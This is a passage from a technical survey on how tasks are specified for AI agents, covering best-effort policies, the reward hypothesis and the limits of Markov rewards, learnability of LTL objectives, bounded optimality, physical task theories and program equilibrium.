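The system has to satisfy φ only on input streams for which some output stream satisfies it. Even this can be impossible. For example, "the output always equals the next input" remains unrealizable, because every input stream has a correct output stream, so the system must still satisfy the requirement on all of them. A best-effort policy exists even for this requirement. The reduction also fails for LTLf, so that paper develops a separate method for runs that end.

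### When chance decides

So far the door could stick forever, as if an opponent controlled it. If each push instead has some fixed chance of working, however small, then "always push" succeeds with probability 1. In *Beyond strong-cyclic* (2022), Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues adapt best-effort policies to such environments. They give a policy one of three values after each history: +1 if it will achieve the goal with probability 1, −1 if it will achieve it with probability 0, and 0 for anything in between. A policy is stochastic best-effort if, after every history it can produce, no other policy has a higher value.

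This definition accepts policies 1 and 3. At the front door, pushing is now as good as using the badge, since both succeed with probability 1. At the side door, pushing has value +1 and ramming has value 0, so the definition rejects policy 2.

"Try your best" therefore has at least three exact meanings, which accept different policies for the same robot. Baral and Zhao's formula accepts only policy 1, the 2021 definition accepts 1 and 2, and the 2022 definition accepts 1 and 3. To choose among them, a designer has to know whether a sticking door is better modeled as an opponent or as a random event, which none of the definitions specifies.

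By design, the 2022 definition does not depend on the size of probabilities between 0 and 1. Aminof and colleagues give the example of an agent that wants to win money at a casino and is offered money it can use only to place one of two bets. It doesn't know either bet's chance of winning, so it can't tell which is better, but it should still accept the money and place one of them. Placing either bet is stochastic best-effort, while refusing the money is not.

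If the chances turned out to be 70% and 10%, both bets would still be stochastic best-effort, although only the first maximises the probability of winning. Most people would say that an agent that knew this and took the 10% bet had not tried its best. Any policy that maximises the probability is stochastic best-effort, so the definition is a minimum standard.

Sometimes no policy maximises the probability. Suppose the agent may place a single bet, whose chance of winning is 1/3 now, 2/5 after waiting one step, 3/7 after two, and so on, approaching 1/2. Waiting one more step always improves the odds, but an agent that waits forever never wins. Betting at any particular time is stochastic best-effort, while waiting forever isn't.

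Aminof and colleagues also prove that if a policy with finite memory is stochastic best-effort for one set of probabilities, it is stochastic best-effort for every other set that allows the same outcomes. They assume that the set of possible outcomes depends only on the current state and action, and that no possible outcome's probability shrinks towards zero over time. A designer who knows only which outcomes are possible can therefore make up probabilities, such as giving every outcome of an action an equal chance, and compute a policy that maximises the probability of success under those probabilities. That policy will also be stochastic best-effort for the true probabilities.

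The restriction to finite memory is necessary. Aminof and colleagues describe a policy that keeps an unlimited count, which goes up or down at random, and acts to achieve the goal when the count reaches zero. The count reaches zero with probability 1 if the chance of moving down is at least one half, but it may never reach zero if the chance is lower. The same policy can therefore have different values under different probabilities.

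### Planning and checking

*Planning for Temporally Extended Goals based on alpha-CTL* (dos Santos, de Barros and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that uses α-CTL, a branching-time logic that includes actions. One α-CTL formula means "there is an action whose every outcome satisfies p". This formula is true in the corridor of the badge building and false in the corridor of the plain building. The planner takes a target and a condition to maintain on the way there, and the user chooses whether the policy must be weak, strong or strong-cyclic.

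The planner by dos Santos and colleagues solved every strong-cyclic task in four standard sets of planning problems. A competing planner, PR2, was slightly faster overall but can't handle conditions that must hold along the way to the goal. When given such a condition, describing the dead ends to avoid, the dos Santos planner became faster.

The three kinds of policy are not enough by themselves to express "try your best". From the robot's start, only weak policies exist, and a weak policy may ram the side door. In this example, rerunning the planner after each move and always asking for the strongest kind of policy available would produce policy 1. But the procedure that calls the planner would then be comparing the policies, with no formula in α-CTL for that comparison.

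A robot may also have several goals that it cannot guarantee together. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) defines several ways of optimising over such goals. Some let the policy take advantage of how the environment has behaved so far instead of always assuming the worst case.

All of these goals still lead to ordinary decision problems. Zhao proves that checking whether a given policy satisfies a π-CTL* formula is PSPACE-complete. For P-CTL*, a program can compare all the policies that choose actions based only on the current state. The robot has five states and at most three actions in each, counting "wait", so it has at most 243 such policies. Deciding whether any suitable policy exists can take longer, and Zhao shows that it is at least as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time if the environment is described compactly by the conditions and effects of actions. His proof turns a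 two-player game, in which players take turns changing the variables of a logical formula, into a π-CTL* goal.

A best-effort policy always exists, so Wooldridge's question of whether some agent can do the job is trivial for such policies. The difficulty is in the search problem of finding one. This is at least as hard as deciding whether success can be guaranteed, because a best-effort policy guarantees success whenever any policy does. Given a best-effort policy, we can decide whether success can be guaranteed by checking whether the policy succeeds against every environment strategy.

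## Can every task be written as a reward function?

In reinforcement learning, designers usually state a task as a reward function instead of a formula. The function assigns a number to each step of a run, and the agent tries to maximize the expected total. The function is Markov if the number depends only on the current state and action. Because a run may never end, designers usually keep the total finite by multiplying the reward at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1. If a parcel robot gets a reward of 1 for arriving at the office and γ is 0.9, arriving at step 1 is worth 0.9 and at step 10 about 0.35. The discounted reward is therefore higher the sooner the robot arrives, whereas the formula "eventually at the office" is true whenever it arrives.

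The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, proposed in 2004, holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a number the agent receives, called the reward. If this is true, agents need no specification language beyond a description of the environment and a table of rewards. Every task becomes the same optimisation problem, and whether some policy can earn an expected total of at least v is a yes-or-no question. Standard methods answer it in polynomial time when the description lists every state and every transition probability.

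### When the hypothesis holds

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out which goals the hypothesis covers. They treat a goal as a preference between lotteries, where a lottery assigns probabilities to finite histories of observations and actions. One policy is better than another if, from some time onwards, the designer always prefers the lottery it has produced so far. The first four conditions on these preferences come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of choice under uncertainty:

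- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: a designer who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: a designer who prefers A to B still does so after mixing the same chance of C into both.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences that meet these conditions have a utility function, which gives each history a number so that the preferred lottery always has the higher expected utility. A reward function that may depend on the whole history can therefore express these preferences. After each step, the designer sets the reward to the resulting change in the history's utility, and the rewards add up to the final utility.

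A Markov reward requires a fifth condition, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. Suppose we put the same step t in front of two histories. The difference in utility between them must then shrink by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, that depends only on t. A first step can therefore weaken a preference between two continuations but never reverse it. The utility of "t, then h" becomes

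u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

where r is the reward function. Bowling and colleagues prove that such a reward exists exactly when all five conditions hold. Their discount may vary from step to step, which lets them cover more goals than a single γ would.

Reasonable goals can break these conditions. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the hypothesis means rejecting goals with incomparable or incommensurable values. For example, a designer who has no view on how justice compares with mercy violates completeness, because having no view is different from being indifferent.

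Goals that limit an average can violate independence. Suppose a robot should deliver as many parcels as possible while keeping the chance of a collision at or below 10%. Rushing delivers ten parcels with a 20% chance of a collision, and driving carefully delivers five with none, so the designer prefers careful driving. Now suppose the robot tosses a coin and stays idle if it lands tails. Rushing on heads delivers five parcels on average with a 10% chance of a collision, which the limit allows, while careful driving on heads delivers only two and a half on average. The designer now prefers rushing, although the coin toss adds the same chance of idleness to both options.

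### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, start from behaviour instead of preferences over histories. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and an agent, Bob, who maximises whatever reward she gives him. The environment is finite, and policies choose a definite action from the current state alone. Alice's task can take three forms:

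- A set of acceptable policies. The reward must make them all equally good and better than every other policy.
- An ordering of policies, which may be partial. Alice might rank some as great, some as good and some as bad, and have no view on the rest.
- An ordering of trajectories, which are runs of a fixed length. Alice might rank runs that reach the goal safely within 30 steps above runs that only reach a halfway point within 20.

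Abel and colleagues prove that each of the three forms includes tasks that no Markov reward expresses. One small example is enough to show this for all three. In the version below, the agent must take the same action in both of two states. In theirs it must take different actions, but the two problems differ only in their labels.

A robot shuttles between a mail room and an office and can take the north or the south corridor in either direction. Cleaners need one corridor to themselves, so the robot must use the same corridor both ways, but either will do. Let m be the reward for a trip from the mail room and o the reward for a trip from the office, each depending on the corridor. A policy that uses corridor x on the way out and corridor y on the way back earns

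V(x, y) = m(x) + γ o(y) + γ² m(x) + γ³ o(y) + … = (m(x) + γ o(y)) / (1 − γ²)

It follows that

V(north, north) + V(south, south) = V(north, south) + V(south, north)

because each side contains the same four rewards with the same weights. Suppose the two matching policies both earn the highest possible value, v. The two mixed policies must then earn 2v between them. Neither can earn more than v, so each earns exactly v, and the reward gives the robot no reason to avoid them. Letting the matching policies differ in value doesn't help, since they cannot both beat both mixed policies if the two sums are equal. Changing γ doesn't help either, because the equation holds for every γ.

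The task fails the fifth of Bowling and colleagues' conditions. The better corridor for the return is the north one after a trip north and the south one after a trip south. The first step therefore reverses the preference between the corridors, which a Markov reward does not allow.

Another kind of counterexample from Abel and colleagues is less troubling. No reward can distinguish two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches, because both produce the same runs. A designer who cares what a robot would do in a fire can usually solve this by giving fires a small probability in the description of the environment.

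Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 sets at a time, in small environments that typically had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets could not be expressed by any reward function. The share that could be expressed fell as the policies within a set became less alike.

If only one policy is acceptable, a reward is easy to find. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that for any deterministic policy, there is a Markov reward that makes it optimal. For example, the reward can be 1 whenever the agent takes the action the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. But someone who can write this reward already knows what the agent should do in every state, so there is nothing left for optimisation to find. Skalse and Abate prefer to define a task as an ordering of all policies, because learning methods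 often stop short of the best policy, and it then matters which of the others are better.

### Testing whether a reward exists

Whether a task has a Markov reward is an ordinary decision problem, and Abel and colleagues give a polynomial-time method for solving it. For a given policy and environment, we can calculate how often the agent is expected to take each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The policy's value is the sum of each frequency times its reward. "Policy 1 is better than policy 2" is therefore a linear inequality in which the rewards are the unknowns. Linear programming, a standard method for solving such inequalities, either finds suitable rewards or shows that none exist.

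The program only has to compare the acceptable policies with their neighbours, the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. Any policy that isn't optimal can be improved by changing its actions one state at a time. Starting from an acceptable policy, these improvements never leave the acceptable set, since every neighbour is worse, so they end at an optimal policy that is acceptable. Starting from an unacceptable policy, they must enter the set through a neighbour. That neighbour is at least as good as the starting policy and worse than every acceptable one, so the starting policy is also worse than every acceptable one.

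"Polynomial" here means polynomial in the length of Alice's task, which can be very large. With ten states and four actions, there are 1,048,576 policies, and a complete ordering lists them all. The method also requires that rewards can be any numbers. Abel and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard if every reward must be 0 or 1.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) interprets the theorem as a limit of one syntax for writing goals. The corridor example supports this reading, because one English sentence can state the task and a simple program can carry it out. The task is inexpressible only in a notation that must score each trip independently of the others.

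### Adding memory to the reward

We can repair the corridor task by adding the robot's first action to the state. This gives five states instead of two: the mail room at the start, and each of the two rooms combined with "went north first" or "went south first". The first trip earns nothing, and every later trip earns 1 if it uses the same corridor as the first. When γ is 0.9, always going north earns 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, and so does always going south. Going out by the north corridor and back by the south earns about 4.3. Any robot that switches corridors misses at least one reward, so it earns less than 9. Bowling and colleagues report that in 2022 Abel and others published a general procedure for this kind of repair.

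A reward machine does the same without changing the description of the building. It is a finite-state machine that reads each step of the run, updates its own state, and outputs the reward function to use for that step. The machine for the corridor task has the states "start", "north" and "south". After the first trip, it moves from "start" to the state for the corridor the agent used, and then rewards trips through that corridor. If the agent can see the machine's state as well as the room, the reward is Markov again, and ordinary learning methods apply.

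This repair keeps the reward hypothesis but makes it less simple. The rewards in the corridor task are only 0 and 1, and nearly everything specific to the task is in the machine's states and transitions. Someone still has to decide which facts about the past matter and write them in an exact notation, which is what a specification language is for.

An ordinary reward machine has finitely many states, so it cannot count without limit. For example, a robot might have to collect some parcels and then make exactly as many deliveries. If it never collects more than 100 parcels, a reward machine with enough states can keep count, but if there is no maximum, none can. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) instead generates rewards with a language for monitoring running programs. This language can count events and compare new ones with earlier ones, so the rewards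 cover tasks that ordinary reward machines cannot express.

### Several objectives, risk and possibility

Skalse and Abate study three groups of tasks that people commonly want done, and prove that Markov rewards cannot express most of the tasks in each group.

Some tasks have several objectives, each with its own reward function. A designer might put safety strictly before speed, or try to improve whichever objective is doing worst. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking of policies based on several objectives only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of the separate rewards. The result resembles Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, which derives a weighted sum of individual utilities from conditions on a group's preferences.

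Suppose a robot serves two floors, and the designer judges a policy by the floor that receives fewer parcels on average:

| Policy | Floor 1 | Floor 2 | Designer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The designer ranks A and B equally, so a weighted sum must give both floors the same weight. C then gets the same total as A and B, although the designer prefers C.

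Even a reward that depends on the whole history cannot reproduce this ranking. If the robot tosses a coin once to choose between A and B, each floor receives five parcels on average, so the designer prefers the coin toss to both A and B. This preference violates independence, which such a reward requires.

In the second group of tasks, the designer wants to avoid risk. Skalse and Abate give the example of preferring a certain total of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble has the higher average, 5.5. Economists usually model such caution with a utility that grows more slowly than the total. The square root, for example, gives the certain option 2.24 and the gamble an average of 1.66. But no Markov reward has a total equal to the square root of another Markov reward's total. Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markov rewards rank every conceivable run the same way, and γ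 is at least 0.5, one total is a rescaled version of the other, possibly with a constant added.

Memory does help here. In the simplest case, without discounting, we can add the amount earned so far to the state and set each step's reward to the increase in the square root of that amount. Bowling and colleagues also recommend enlarging the state for a risk-sensitive goal they discuss. But the amount earned may take infinitely many values, so a finite reward machine may not be enough.

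The third group, which Skalse and Abate call modal tasks, depends on what the agent could do as well as on what it does. Their example is "you should always be able to return to the start state". An agent can satisfy this without ever going back, so rewarding it for going back would specify a different task. For a robot in one particular building, the designer can list the rooms with no way back and attach a penalty to each. Skalse and Abate prove that an ordinary reward exists for any modal task in any one environment, but that no single reward works in all environments unless the task only appears to depend on what is possible.

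The same difficulty applies to Baral and Zhao's goals, because a reward that depends only on the run gives "always push" the same total with or without the badge.

Given a map and a branching-time formula, a program could list the rooms with no way back and produce the reward automatically. But the formula is then the specification, and the reward is compiled from it for one building. This approach also requires a map, and Skalse and Abate object that reinforcement learning is meant for environments that nobody has mapped.

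None of these results concerns what agents can compute. Skalse and Abate cite existing learning algorithms for particular tasks in all three groups, which optimise something other than the expected total of a Markov reward.

### Seventeen ways to state an objective

If Markov rewards are too limited, we might look for a better notation that covers everything. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 candidates. They count one formalism as at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. They settled this question for all 289 ordered pairs. Each of the following five can express a ranking that the other four cannot:

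| Formalism | How it scores a policy |
|---|---|
| Reward machines | Expected discounted total of rewards that depend on a finite memory of the run |
| Linear temporal logic (LTL) | Probability that the run satisfies a formula |
| Limit-average reward | Average reward per step over an endless run |
| Outer nonlinear Markov reward | Any chosen function of the expected discounted total |
| Regularised reward | Expected discounted total, minus a penalty based on how the policy randomises its actions |

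Logic can express some rankings of policies that rewards cannot. For example, a robot in front of a working door might push it with probability p at each step. If p is above zero, however small, the robot eventually gets in with probability 1. If p is zero, it never does. The formula "eventually in the office" therefore ranks all the pushing policies equally and above the one that never pushes. A Markov reward or a reward machine cannot produce this ranking, because its expected total changes continuously with p. If the total is the same for every p above zero, it must be the same at zero too.

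In other cases LTL is the weaker notation. A formula is either true or false of a run, so in an environment without chance it cannot rank three fixed routes as best, second-best and worst. A reward can rank them by giving them different totals. Limit-average reward, however, ignores anything that happens only in the first part of an endless run, so it cannot penalise a robot for settling in the office a year late.

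An outer nonlinear reward, which applies a nonlinear function to the average reward, can express the task "succeed with probability at least one half, and anything beyond that doesn't matter". Scoring each run and averaging the scores cannot express this task, because if successful runs score higher than failed ones, a 90% chance of success gets a higher average than a 60% chance.

Some rankings of policies cannot be expressed in any notation that gives each policy a single real number. Suppose safety comes strictly first, speed only breaks ties, and both can vary continuously. Each level of safety then needs its own interval of numbers, to leave room for slower and faster policies at that level. The intervals cannot overlap, so each contains a fraction that no other interval contains. But there are more levels of safety than there are fractions, so it is impossible to assign the numbers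 this way.

A designer could always rank the policies directly, which can express any ranking, but the list may be endless. Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive of the other formalisms are also too hard to optimise in general. They leave the trade-off between expressive power and difficulty to later work, and they consider only policies that depend on the current state. They advise choosing a formalism to suit the task.

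### What it costs to learn a task stated in logic

Tasks can be easier to specify in logic than with rewards. Littman, Topcu and colleagues, who proposed LTL-style tasks for reinforcement learning in 2017, remarked that it is hard to say how many dollars a scuffed wall or a dropped fork should cost. Several standard exercises for learning agents take only a few symbols in LTL. Balancing a pole on a cart is "always up", and swinging a pendulum upright and keeping it there is "eventually always up".

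The difficulty arises when the agent has to learn about its environment by trial and error. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, use a standard requirement for learning methods. After some number of practice steps, the method must, with probability at least 1 − δ, output a policy whose chance of success is within ε of the best possible. The number of steps may depend on ε, δ and the number of states and actions, but not on the environment's unknown probabilities. Yang and colleagues prove that a method can meet this requirement for an LTL formula only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run satisfies the formula. "Eventually at the office" and "never on the stairs" both fail this test, since a run can last any number of steps before the agent first reaches the office or the stairs.

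The argument uses two environments that look almost the same. Suppose a door has two buttons. Each press of one button opens the door with probability p, and each press of the other jams it forever with probability p. Otherwise nothing happens. In one building the left button opens the door, and in the other the right button does. A robot that has never seen the door open or jam can only guess which building it is in. If it keeps pressing the button it chose, it gets in with probability 1 if it guessed correctly and never gets in if it guessed wrongly.

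If p is one in a billion, a million practice presses leave about a 99.9% chance that the robot has seen nothing. Practising for longer helps for this p, but there is always a smaller p for which it isn't enough. The number of practice steps must be at least

log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For a 10% chance of failure, that is about 1,600 steps when p is one in a thousand and 1.6 million when p is one in a million. Yang and colleagues also tested several published learning algorithms in a similar environment, with values of p from 0.1 down to 0.001, and the algorithms needed more practice as p fell.

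A discounted reward for entering the office avoids the problem. When p is one in a billion and γ is 0.9, even the correct button has an expected value of only about one hundred-millionth, so choosing the wrong one loses almost nothing. The guarantee is possible because discounting gives very late success almost no value. Average reward over an endless run isn't discounted, and Yang and colleagues note that it also lacks the guarantee. The problem therefore comes from making the objective depend on the unlimited future without discounting, whether the designer states the task in logic or in numbers.

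The theorem also assumes that the environment's probabilities are unknown. Someone with a full description of the environment can compute a policy without any practice, and partial knowledge also helps. Yang and colleagues cite a 2014 algorithm that can give the guarantee if the designer supplies a lower limit for every non-zero probability. For example, if every possible outcome of pressing a button has at least a one-in-a-thousand chance, a few thousand presses will almost certainly reveal which button opens the door.

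Designers can also change the task. If it has a deadline, such as "at the office within 500 steps", a fixed number of steps is enough to tell whether the agent succeeded, so the guarantee is available again. Some languages state such deadlines more compactly than LTL does. Littman, Topcu and colleagues instead argued for a discounted variant of LTL, after finding an environment in which an agent could not feasibly learn a task with no time limit. Yang and colleagues did not determine which of these LTL-like languages allow the guarantee, but they expect that several that approximate LTL with a discount do.

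## What must a task description say about the agent itself?

Formulas and reward functions usually define success by a robot's actions and their effects. But success can also depend on how fast the robot's computer runs, how much fuel its body burns, or what its source code contains. A designer can add a description of the computer, body or code to the problem's input. The result is usually an ordinary computational problem again, but a larger one, and someone has to supply the extra description.

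### The best program for a given machine

A perfectly rational agent, in Russell and Subramanian's sense, has the agent function with the highest expected utility. In timed chess and many other tasks, that function isn't feasible on a real computer, so they look for the best program instead of the best function. Given a machine M and a set of environments E, with a probability for each, they call a program bounded-optimal if it is

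l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that run on M

Here V(l, M, E) is the expected utility when machine M runs program l in an environment drawn from E, and "argmax" picks the program that maximises it. This is a constrained optimisation problem, with the machine as the constraint. It has a solution whenever there are finitely many programs to choose from. For example, a computer with 8 megabytes of program memory can hold any of about 2 to the power of 67 million programs, and at least one of them has the best expected results at tournament chess.

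We could instead ask the agent to find the best way of thinking about each decision as it comes up. But finding it also takes time, and is often harder than making the decision. In bounded optimality, the designer does the optimising, so the agent only has to run the program.

Russell and Subramanian's main example is a machine that sorts letters by reading their postcodes with neural networks. It has to send each letter to a bin before the next one arrives. When a signal announces the next letter, the machine uses the answer of the most accurate network that has finished. Suppose it has a fast network that takes two seconds and is right 40% of the time, and a slow one that takes five seconds and is right 70%. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment within ten seconds, and the machine rejects the current letter if neither network has finished in time.

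| Program | Expected share of letters sorted correctly |
|---|---|
| Fast network only | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 |
| Slow network only | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 |
| Fast network, then slow network | 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.41 |

In the last row, the fast network finishes after two seconds and the slow one after seven. The next letter arrives between those times with probability 0.5, and later with probability 0.3.

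If the next letter always arrives after exactly six seconds, the slow network alone is best. But on a machine that runs at half the speed, the slow network needs ten seconds and never finishes, so the fast network alone is best. So we can't tell which program to choose without knowing the machine.

Russell and Subramanian's simulation used 40 networks, and the slower ones were more accurate. When letters arrived every ten seconds on average, the best sequence did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. They prove that some optimal sequence runs its networks in order of increasing accuracy. That still leaves 2⁴⁰ candidates, or about a trillion, but their method finds the best one in a number of steps proportional to n²L, where n is the number of networks and L is their total running time. For networks that take 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 40 seconds, n²L is about 1.3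 million.

Once the description includes the machine, we can also ask the yes-or-no question of whether some program for M achieves an expected utility of at least v. If there are finitely many environments and every run has a maximum length, a computer can in principle answer this by trying every program. This is infeasible for chess in 8 megabytes. The search was easy for the mail sorter because Russell and Subramanian considered only sequences of ready-made networks.

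Another drawback is that the answer applies to only one machine, so a new chip requires a new search. Russell and Subramanian reduce this problem with a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if, for some constant k, running the program on a machine k times faster makes its worst-case results at least as good as any other program's on the original machine, in all sufficiently complex environments. Complexity theory ignores constant factors in a similar way. They prove that the two standards coincide for tasks that give the whole input at the start and reward only correct answers, with more reward for faster ones. On such tasks, a program is asymptotically bounded-optimal exactly when its running time has the lowest possible growth rate. Limited resources therefore don't set agents apart from other programs, although an agent's utility can depend on time in more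 complicated ways.

A faster machine can also make up for not knowing the deadline. Suppose we run the best program for a deadline of one second, then the best for two seconds, four, eight and so on, and keep the best answer so far. If a rival program has t seconds, some deadline on our list is at least t but less than 2t. Our runs up to and including that one take less than 4t seconds in total. A machine four times as fast finishes them within t seconds, with an answer at least as good as the rival's.

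### Tasks in the physical world

Thórisson and colleagues want a task theory to do for AI what physics does for aircraft design. An engineer who has to move 300 passengers across the Atlantic within eight hours can derive requirements for the aircraft, and can predict how a stronger headwind will affect it. AI researchers have no comparable way to relate a system's results on one task to its results on another. Thórisson and colleagues list six things that a task theory should support:

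1. Comparing tasks, whether similar or not.
2. Moving between abstract and concrete versions of a task.
3. Estimating the time, energy, cost of errors and other resources that a task requires.
4. Describing a task's complexity with measurable quantities, such as how late feedback arrives and how much instruction the performer gets.
5. Breaking tasks into subtasks.
6. Constructing new tasks by combining or varying old ones, or from a specification.

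Their definitions start with a world, which consists of variables, their initial values, the range of values each can take, rules for how they change, and relations that always hold. A problem has an initial state, goal states to reach, and failure states to avoid. It becomes a task when someone assigns it to an agent. The agent's body is part of the world and consists of two lists of variables, those the controller can read and those it can set.

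In one example, a car with a mass of 2 has to travel 8 units along a frictionless road with 10 joules of fuel. A controller reads the car's position and sets the engine's power. One controller runs the engine at full power, so the car burns all its fuel in the first second and coasts to the target, arriving after 2.863 seconds. Another runs it at 0.15 joules per second, and the car arrives after 9.865 seconds with 8.52 joules left. Both controllers succeed if the task is to arrive within ten seconds, but only the second succeeds if the car must also have at least five joules left.

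Thórisson and colleagues start from physics instead of computer science for two main reasons. Every action, observation and deliberation takes time and energy, so a description that leaves out time and energy treats them as unlimited. And although researchers disagree about what intelligence consists of, they can measure the physical features of tasks. In physical terms, achievement and maintenance tasks differ only in how long the goal state must last, because any goal state has to last at least long enough for someone to detect it.

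One proposed measure is the share of all possible action sequences that solve the task, which is the chance that a performer acting at random succeeds. When one task follows another, we multiply their shares. If a task has ten steps and one of the four possible actions is correct at each step, the share is about one in a million.

Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, instead measures a task's difficulty by the computation needed to find a program that performs it well enough. A program's score on a task is between 0 and 1, and a program is acceptable if its expected score is at least 1 − ε, where ε is a tolerance that the tester chooses. The simplest measure of difficulty is the length in bits of the shortest acceptable program. Another quantity also counts computation:

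LS(π, μ) = L(π) + log₂ S(π, μ)

L(π) is the length of program π in bits, and S(π, μ) is the expected number of steps it takes on task μ. The formula uses a logarithm because it measures the work of finding the program by trying every candidate. There are 2ᴸ strings of L bits, so running each for S steps takes 2ᴸ × S steps, and the base-2 logarithm of that is L + log₂ S.

A task has no definite difficulty until someone sets a tolerance, which is how far short of a perfect score a result can fall and still be acceptable. For example, researchers have tested dolphins, sea lions and many other animals on choosing the panel with fewer dots. Hernández-Orallo shows that a program can do well at this without counting. It picks random points on each panel and chooses the panel where fewer of them land on a dot. Because the dots vary in size, the program sometimes gets it wrong. It scores about 0.87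 with 100 points per panel, 0.85 with 50 and 0.75 with 10. Many studies treat 80% as success, which corresponds to a tolerance of 0.2. Only the 10-point version falls short of that standard, but all three would fall short if the tolerance were 0.05.

Judging how difficult a test is requires knowing what happens inside the program, because the score depends only on what the program does and when. Suppose the task is to press a button soon after a light comes on. A program that checks the light a million times a second will score almost perfectly. One that checks ten times a second and sleeps in between can also do reasonably well, with far less computation.

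This notion of difficulty also differs from computational complexity, which describes, for example, how the time needed to sort a list grows with its length. Hernández-Orallo is concerned with how hard it is to come up with the sorting program. The task must also include many varied instances, since otherwise a program could memorise the answers. If the panel with fewer dots were always on the left, a program that always chose left would succeed.

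The physical and computational measures can give very different difficulties for the same task. Suppose a screen shows a ten-letter word and the agent has to type it. An agent that types ten random letters succeeds about once in 141 trillion attempts, so the task looks very hard by Thórisson and colleagues' ratio. But "type what is on the screen" is a short program, so the task is easy by Hernández-Orallo's measure. The ratio leaves out the information on the screen, although Thórisson and colleagues' fourth requirement is that a task theory should take such information into account.

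In the driving task, the computational measure misses how much fuel the car needs. If we double the car's mass, it needs twice as much fuel to arrive at the same time, but the controller's program barely changes, since it only has to set the power to 0.3 instead of 0.15. Thórisson and colleagues criticize existing analyses of tasks, including a related paper by Hernández-Orallo, for not going beyond measures of complexity and difficulty. The criticism is fair if we want to know how much fuel a trip takes. But physical quantities do little to explain why one Sudoku puzzle is harder than another, since writing in the answers takes about the same energy for both.

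*Towards a Theory of Causally Grounded Tasks* (Belenchia, 2021), a master's thesis that Thórisson co-supervised, develops the 2016 proposal. It adds subgoals, constraints, and start and stop times to the definition of a task. Its diagrams show which variables cause changes in which others, and mark those the agent can change, those it can observe and those the goal concerns. Belenchia also separates a task's "intricacy", which depends only on its physics, from its difficulty for a particular controller. He works through the example of balancing a pole on a cart, but still says that no comprehensive theory of tasks exists. Five years of work had therefore produced better definitions and small examples, but nothing comparable to what the aircraft engineer has.

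Thórisson and colleagues' proposal also doesn't require a new kind of problem. The car's world is a list of variables with rules for updating them, which is a program, and they simulate it on a computer. Starting from physics determines which quantities go into the description, such as mass and fuel. The difficulty is in the modelling. They expect even washing the dishes or buying bread to involve large numbers of variables and rules. Physical sensors are also imprecise, so goals need margins of error. And if the modeller gets the friction wrong, a program may find the best controller for the modelled road rather than the real one.

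### Opponents that read the program

An agent's source code can affect how well it does if other agents can read it. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, studies games in which each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs before it acts. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit the idea to a 1988 paper by Howard and the formal treatment to Tennenholtz.

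Tennenholtz's main example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two programmers each decide whether to let the public use their disk space (cooperate) or not (defect). Suppose each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting gets a programmer more whatever the other does, so if they choose their actions directly, both defect and get 1 each.

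Suppose a player submits a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Later authors call this program CliqueBot. The table shows what three programs earn against three opponents.

| Program | Against "always cooperate" | Against "always defect" | Against CliqueBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| "Always defect" | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| CliqueBot with an added comment | 3 | 1 | 1 |

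Against an opponent with a fixed action, all three programs behave the same way and earn the same amount. CliqueBot, however, cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. If both players submit CliqueBot, neither can gain by switching, because the other player's CliqueBot would then defect and the player who switched would get at most 1. Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium. He also proves that such programs can sustain any outcome players could reach by choosing their strategies independently, as long as each player gets at least what they could secure if the others tried to punish them.

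Two programs that behave identically towards everyone can still get different payoffs because their texts differ. The programs in the table don't show this, since they respond differently to CliqueBot's text. Suppose instead that an opponent cooperates only with programs whose entire text is "cooperate". A player who submits exactly this text gets 2. If the player adds a comment, the program still cooperates with everyone, but the opponent now defects and the player gets 0. Laurence and colleagues define an agent as a function from runs to actions, which makes these two programs the same agent, so for this task we need to define the agent as a text.

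With that change, the game is ordinary again. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of program as a move in a standard game. For any pair of programs, we run each on the other's text and look up the payoffs for the resulting actions. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this larger game, meaning that neither player can gain by being the only one to switch programs. The framework is also written in Lean, a general-purpose language for computer-checked proofs, so the setting doesn't need its own specification language.

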